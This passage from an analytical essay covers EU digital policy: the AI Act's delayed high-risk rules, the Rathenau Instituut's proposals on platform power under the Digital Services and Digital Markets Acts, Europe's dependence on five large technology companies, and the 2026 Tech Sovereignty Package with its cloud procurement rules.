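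Some of Jasanoff's criticisms apply to the Act itself. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU’s AI Act* argues that the duties on companies that supply high-risk systems are "primarily structured around internal market objectives". Experts also keep a large role. Two European standardisation bodies are writing technical standards, and the law presumes that systems meeting them comply with the corresponding requirements. Technical committees may therefore have considerable influence over how much bias is acceptable in a hiring system.

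The Act goes well beyond the concerns of 2019 in one respect, because the Council and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The remark about single-purpose AI no longer applies to these models, which include the large language models behind chatbots. Providers of the most advanced models must now address several risks, including "loss of human control", according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

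### Delays, amendments and the cost to innovation

Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the rules for high-risk systems have not. In July the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the rules for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI in products that already have their own safety legislation by a year, to 2 August 2028.

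The amendment loosened parts of the law, but it also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The amendment also allows more organisations to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Privacy and equal treatment conflict here, because an employer cannot easily check whether its software disadvantages a minority without knowing who belongs to it. The amendment weakened the requirement on AI literacy, so organisations must now support their staff's literacy but need not guarantee any particular level.

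EU legislators attributed the delay mainly to late technical standards and late national authorities. The standardisation bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published a single standard by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. The Commission had an evaluation unit of 36 people when its new powers over advanced models began, Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The institute's 2019 warning about supervisors and Jasanoff's warning about the capacity of states both seem to have been justified.

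Critics of the Act see a deeper problem. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and she considers the changes "more cosmetic than real". If she is right, companies will face much the same problem in December 2027.

Van Est's essay discusses a broader worry that ALLEA, the European federation of academies, expressed in 2019. ALLEA feared that Europe was losing its technological advantage, and with it the living standards and political power that protect its values. It wondered whether Europe was placing human dignity too far above economic growth. This is a better argument than a general complaint about red tape, because it implies that strict protection of values could eventually undermine them.

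De Jong and colleagues' argument partly answers this. They argued that unclear law creates uncertainty about rights and obligations, and in their British example early standards gave developers something to build on. The AI Act's first years partly fit both views. Legislators conceded that compliance had been a heavier burden than expected, but they blamed missing standards and authorities, which suggests poor preparation more than a problem with binding law. Nor does a heavy burden show that innovation has been lost. The main high-risk duties do not apply yet, so companies have so far borne only the cost of preparing for them, although some may already have decided to invest elsewhere.

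The delay also hurts job applicants. They have a right to an explanation only if the system is classified as high-risk, and the classification rules are among those postponed, so a rejected applicant probably cannot use this right before December 2027. Even after that, suppliers can keep selling a hiring system that was on the market before the deadline, without additional obligations, as long as they do not significantly change its design.

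## Platform power and Europe's digital autonomy

The AI Act mostly does not address the market power of technology companies. The Rathenau Instituut raised that subject with the Dutch parliament in December 2020, while Peters was director, in a message called *Online platformen, offline impact* ("Online platforms, offline impact"). The institute argued that ordinary competition law is too narrow to prevent the harm that platforms do to society. It proposed a test that also weighs social harm, and wanted governments to regulate some platforms as utilities, like energy or telephone networks.

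### A holiday flat under two tests

A competition authority usually defines a market and asks whether a merger, or the conduct of a dominant company, leaves customers in that market worse off. The simplest sign of harm is a higher price. European authorities also look at quality, choice and innovation, but they mostly consider the effects on people who buy or sell in the market.

Suppose two holiday rental platforms in a city want to merge. A hotel room costs 180 euros a night and a flat on either platform costs 120 euros. Owners have taken 4,000 flats off the ordinary housing market and let each of them to tourists for 250 nights a year, so visitors save 60 million euros a year. Under a consumer-price test, the competition authority asks whether the merged company could raise its fees, and approves the merger if competition from hotels would prevent this.

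The wider test includes the residents. If the shortage of flats adds 20 euros a month to the rent of 200,000 tenants, they pay 48 million euros more a year. Their landlords receive that amount, so the test registers a harm only if it gives tenants' interests more weight or treats affordable housing as a value in itself. How much weight to give them is a political question. By the institute's own reasoning, a parliament or city council should answer it, and a competition authority should at most apply the answer.

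The test also doesn't show how to fix the problem. Blocking the merger would not return any flats to the housing market, and stronger competition between platforms might lower their fees and attract more owners. A cap on the number of nights a home can be let would help more, but a city can only enforce it if it knows which homes are being let and by whom. Peters complained in 2017 that only Airbnb had this information for Amsterdam. Since May 2026, an EU regulation has required rental platforms to pass such data to the authorities in places where hosts must register.

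Utility regulation typically requires a company to serve everyone on reasonable terms, while a regulator supervises access and sometimes prices. It suits holiday rentals badly because visitors can book a hotel, but works much better for an app store, since developers have few other ways to reach the owners of a phone.

### What the institute wanted from the two platform laws

In December 2020, the European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, which covers online services' duties to their users, and the Digital Markets Act, which covers the market conduct of gatekeepers. Gatekeepers are platforms that businesses and consumers cannot easily avoid if they want to reach each other. The Rathenau Instituut's *De toekomst van online platformen (2)* ("The future of online platforms"), a message to parliament of 9 September 2021, assessed both proposals. It came out four weeks after Peters'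 death, so its verdicts are the institute's, not hers.

The institute liked the Digital Services Act's focus on illegal content. Much of what circulates online is legal but harmful, such as posts that glorify unhealthily thin bodies, and forcing platforms to remove it could lead to censorship. The institute preferred to intervene in how such posts spread, because platforms design the recommendation systems that spread them. It wanted users to see why they receive a post, as the proposed act already required for advertisements, and to be able to change the recommendation system if they no longer want such posts.

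The final law does part of this. Platforms must explain the main criteria behind their recommendations in their terms and conditions, and the largest must offer at least one recommendation option that does not rely on profiling. A general explanation in the terms and conditions is less useful than one attached to the post, because few people read the terms.

The Rathenau Instituut also called it a missed opportunity that the proposal ignored international standards on business and human rights. The final text mentions the United Nations' principles, but only in its preamble. The institute suggested measuring the law's effect on human rights after about two years, since waiting five might be too long. Legislators kept to roughly five years, and the first full evaluation is due in November 2027. When the Dutch parliament debated its implementing law in October 2024, the institute was still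 making the same case in *Zet grondrechten centraal bij uitvoering Digitaledienstenverordening (DSA)* (2024) ("Put fundamental rights at the centre").

The Rathenau Instituut criticised the proposed Digital Markets Act more harshly because it limited what gatekeepers could do with data but hardly limited what they could collect. The institute thought that large stores of data were the basis of gatekeepers' power. It gave the example of consent screens, where accepting takes one click and refusing takes several. It wanted refusing to be as easy as accepting, and it did not want users to be asked again at every visit.

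The final Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to get consent before combining personal data from different services. If a user refuses, the gatekeeper may ask again for the same purpose only once a year. The Digital Services Act bans manipulative design, but exempts practices that data protection law already covers, which probably include most consent screens. It also bans platforms from using profiles to target advertisements at minors. These limits are real, but a gatekeeper can still collect a great deal of data within a single service. The institute had also asked for a public debate on who may own and exploit collected data, and neither law settles that question.

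The message's last point was about autonomy. App stores, search engines and social media had become crucial to public debate and to contact between government and citizens. The institute compared them with energy, telecommunications, education and the media, which European governments have traditionally regulated more strictly. It found that the two proposals gave Europe no control over these functions, and advised a political discussion about whether foreign companies with private interests should control them.

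The final Digital Markets Act requires Apple and Google to allow rival app stores on their phones, and requires Google to share some search data with competing search engines on fair terms. Gatekeepers must also let rival services connect to their messaging services, but not to their social networks. Europeans therefore have more ways to avoid the gatekeepers than in 2021, but the same companies still run the main services.

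The institute's wording combines two objections, that the companies are foreign and that they serve private interests. A Dutch search engine funded by advertising would resolve only the first.

### How five companies keep their position

After EU negotiators agreed on both laws in April 2022, the Rathenau Instituut announced research into the causes of Europe's remaining dependence in *How can Europe reduce its digital dependence on large platform companies?* The institute published the results in July 2025, under Eefje Cuppen. In *Achter de macht van big tech* ("Behind the power of Big Tech"), Van Eeden, Karstens and colleagues (2025) set out to explain the position of Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. They acknowledged that these companies had created a lot of value, including almost unlimited access to information and easier access to customers for small firms.

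A model called the "stack" divides digital technology into seven layers: raw materials, chips, networks, devices, cloud computing, software, and data and AI. Amazon has a central position in four of these layers, Microsoft and Alphabet in three, and Apple and Meta in two. Because each layer depends on the others, someone who avoids one of the five companies will probably end up using another.

Their first explanation is that success reinforces itself. Every new user makes a social network more useful to the others and more attractive to advertisers. Serving one more user costs the company almost nothing, and data about that user help it improve the service and attract more users.

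This growth brings in money, data, computing power and skilled staff, which the companies can use to enter other markets. Alphabet, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon bought 329 companies between 2015 and 2021. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had 63 per cent of the world market for cloud infrastructure. These figures are more informative than the study's comparison of Apple's stock market value with the British economy, because that comparison measures the value of a whole company against a single year's output.

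The companies also protect their position by buying rivals, favouring their own services, restricting access to data and lobbying governments. The British regulator Ofcom found in 2023 that cloud customers face high charges for moving their data elsewhere and technical obstacles when combining services from different suppliers. These barriers make it harder for customers to leave when prices rise.

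Van Eeden and colleagues thought this concentration was unlikely to shrink by itself. Newcomers can succeed, as OpenAI, which was not one of the five, did when it became a leading AI company. But it did so with billions from Microsoft and on supercomputers that Microsoft helped to supply.

In her foreword, Cuppen wrote that teachers, family doctors, bank employees and scientists can no longer work without American technology companies. One risk is that a service fails or someone cuts off access to it. The other is that public organisations gradually lose control of their own work, for example when a platform's designers choose the educational principles behind a digital classroom. Unlike an outage, a change in how a school teaches may go unnoticed for years. Peters had raised a similar worry about navigation systems in 2021.

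### From limiting power to building alternatives

The Rathenau Instituut's *From digital dependence to digital autonomy*, an English summary of March 2026, distinguishes three strategies. Governments can limit Big Tech's power, strengthen public organisations' position when dealing with these companies, or make public organisations more independent of them. If schools negotiate jointly with Microsoft, for instance, they may get better privacy terms and a lower price, but they still cannot leave Microsoft. The institute thinks only the last strategy builds digital autonomy, because it requires alternatives that people actually use.

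Most of the institute's advice is about how public bodies buy IT. They should treat these purchases as strategic decisions and make digital autonomy a criterion. They should calculate the cost of switching in advance, keep their own skilled staff, and show that their exit plan works. They should choose "open companies" as well as open-source software, so that no supplier can later claim exclusive rights. The institute wants the same rules for "free" services such as social media and AI applications, which is sensible because an organisation can become dependent on a service it never bought.

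The institute also wants strict enforcement of existing law, open standards that let services work together, and research into what alternative suppliers need. It leaves politicians and society to choose a path, and asks how much autonomy is desirable and which public services should be digital at all.

That last question is close to one Peters liked to ask, which was what a technology is for. The demand for strong supervisors dates from 2019, and the concern for rights and public values is older. Soon after Peters' death, the Rathenau Instituut's *De stand van digitaal Nederland* (2021) ("The state of the digital Netherlands") described fundamental rights as both a lower limit and an incentive to build good public services. Peters had already wanted this kind of independence for universities.

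The confidence that public bodies can change the market as customers is new. In 2017 Peters wanted to talk with Google and Facebook about public values. In 2025 Cuppen wrote that even curbing such companies' power was not enough, and that alternative suppliers needed room. The summary's recommendations do not include the 2020 proposal to regulate some platforms as utilities.

This omission matters because buying differently works better for some services than for others. A hospital's managers can replace its office software, but closing its Facebook page would not take their patients off Facebook. The new programme is therefore strongest on cloud services and office software, and weaker on the search engines and social media that the institute singled out in 2021. The summary also doesn't estimate what the switch would cost.

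### The Tech Sovereignty Package

The European Commission has since made dependence a main theme of its technology policy. On 3 June 2026 it presented a second Chips Act, a Cloud and AI Development Act, an open-source strategy and a plan for digital technology in energy, according to the Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026). Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe could not depend on others for the technologies that keep its hospitals running.

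*European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026), by the European think tank Open Future, lists an additional 120 billion euros for semiconductors, 200 billion for data centres by 2036, 100 billion for cloud and AI, and 2 billion over seven years for open source. Most of these amounts are targets the Commission hopes to mobilise, with much of the money coming from private sources. Open source, the part closest to the Rathenau Instituut's advice, gets by far the least.

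The Cloud and AI Development Act comes closest to that advice in its rules on public purchasing. Under the proposal, described in Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*, member states would have to assess the risks of cloud services for critical public tasks. The sensitivity of a task would determine which of four assurance levels a supplier must meet.

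Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion conclude in Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that these rules would probably preserve the status quo. About 70 per cent of public-sector activities would fall under the lowest level and effectively escape the sovereignty assessment. The second level would still allow "sovereign cloud" arrangements that involve the large American providers. The third generally excludes foreign control, but the Commission could make exceptions for associated countries. Warso and Irion also fear that the levels will become a ceiling, which may prevent cities from setting stricter conditions.

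CISPE, the association of European cloud companies, warned that most independent providers could not meet the conditions of the Cloud and AI Development Act and that dependence on American technology would increase (Lauwereys, 2026, *EU’s Cloud and AI Development Act will increase dependency on US tech*). CISPE's members have a commercial interest, but the warning is plausible, since large suppliers can more easily afford certification. Stakeholders, most of them non-European, object that the act discriminates against them, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026, *Cloud and AI development act*).

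The briefing, updated on 18 November 2026, lists the act as legislation in progress, and the Parliament and the Council must both agree to it. Separately, ministers debated a new public procurement act on 3 December, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026). The Rathenau Instituut had recommended using the revision of the procurement rules to increase autonomy. The News International's *EU gains momentum in push for cloud sovereignty* (2026), which draws on Reuters, reports that governments and regulated industries have already begun to consider sovereignty when they award cloud contracts.

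### Scale, concentration and democracy

The economic case for the package comes largely from Mario Draghi, former president of the European Central Bank, whose 2024 report on European competitiveness recommended a cloud and AI act. As EPRS summarises it, Draghi argued that Europe needs computing power and AI for its digital transformation, which would drive growth and eventually raise living standards. The Rathenau Instituut's analysis supports part of this argument. If costs per user fall as a platform grows and more data improve the service, many small European suppliers will struggle to match one large American company. Chip factories and data centres also need enormous investments before they earn anything, so a policy that keeps every supplier small could leave Europe as dependent as before.

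Critics reply that building European suppliers is not enough if nobody curbs market concentration. Suppose all Dutch schools moved from Microsoft to a single European company. An American president could no longer cut them off so easily, and European courts would have more control over the supplier. But the supplier could still raise its prices, and the schools would find it just as hard to leave. The Rathenau Instituut agrees with the critics and calls preventing new concentrations of power, "including among European players", an important precondition for digital autonomy.

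Both sides have a point, and whose point matters more depends on the layer of technology. Several suppliers can provide office software if they use open standards. Where only a very large company can provide a service, Europe could accept the company's size and regulate its terms, as governments do with electricity grids. The utility regulation that the institute proposed under Peters would suit such cases well.

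Richard Youngs, a political scientist who works on European democracy, raised a different objection in 2025, that sovereignty policy sidelines democracy. The June 2026 package gives this some support, since none of its four parts is devoted to social media, search engines or app stores, which the institute had linked to public debate. Sovereignty also appeals to politicians with very different ideas about democracy. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on European technological sovereignty* (2026) records that the rapporteur for the Parliament's January 2026 resolution was Sarah Knafo, a member of a nationalist group.

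The objection can go too far. The Digital Services Act already deals with platforms' effects on public debate, and the Commission's own research centre includes people's rights and skills in its definition of digital sovereignty. Peters' worries about energy data and ports also suggest that voters gain little from decisions their government cannot carry out.

Still, a state can control its own technology without giving its citizens a say in how the state uses it. In a June position paper, the Rathenau Instituut (2026) noted that 127 civil society organisations and the Dutch cabinet were worried about a Commission proposal to simplify digital rules for companies. If Europe weakens people's rights over their data while it subsidises data centres, it may become more sovereign without becoming more democratic. Open Future suggests modest safeguards for the cloud act. An independent board of national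 authorities, rather than the Commission, would coordinate the act's application, and the public would have a say before the Commission exempts a foreign country from the stricter rules.
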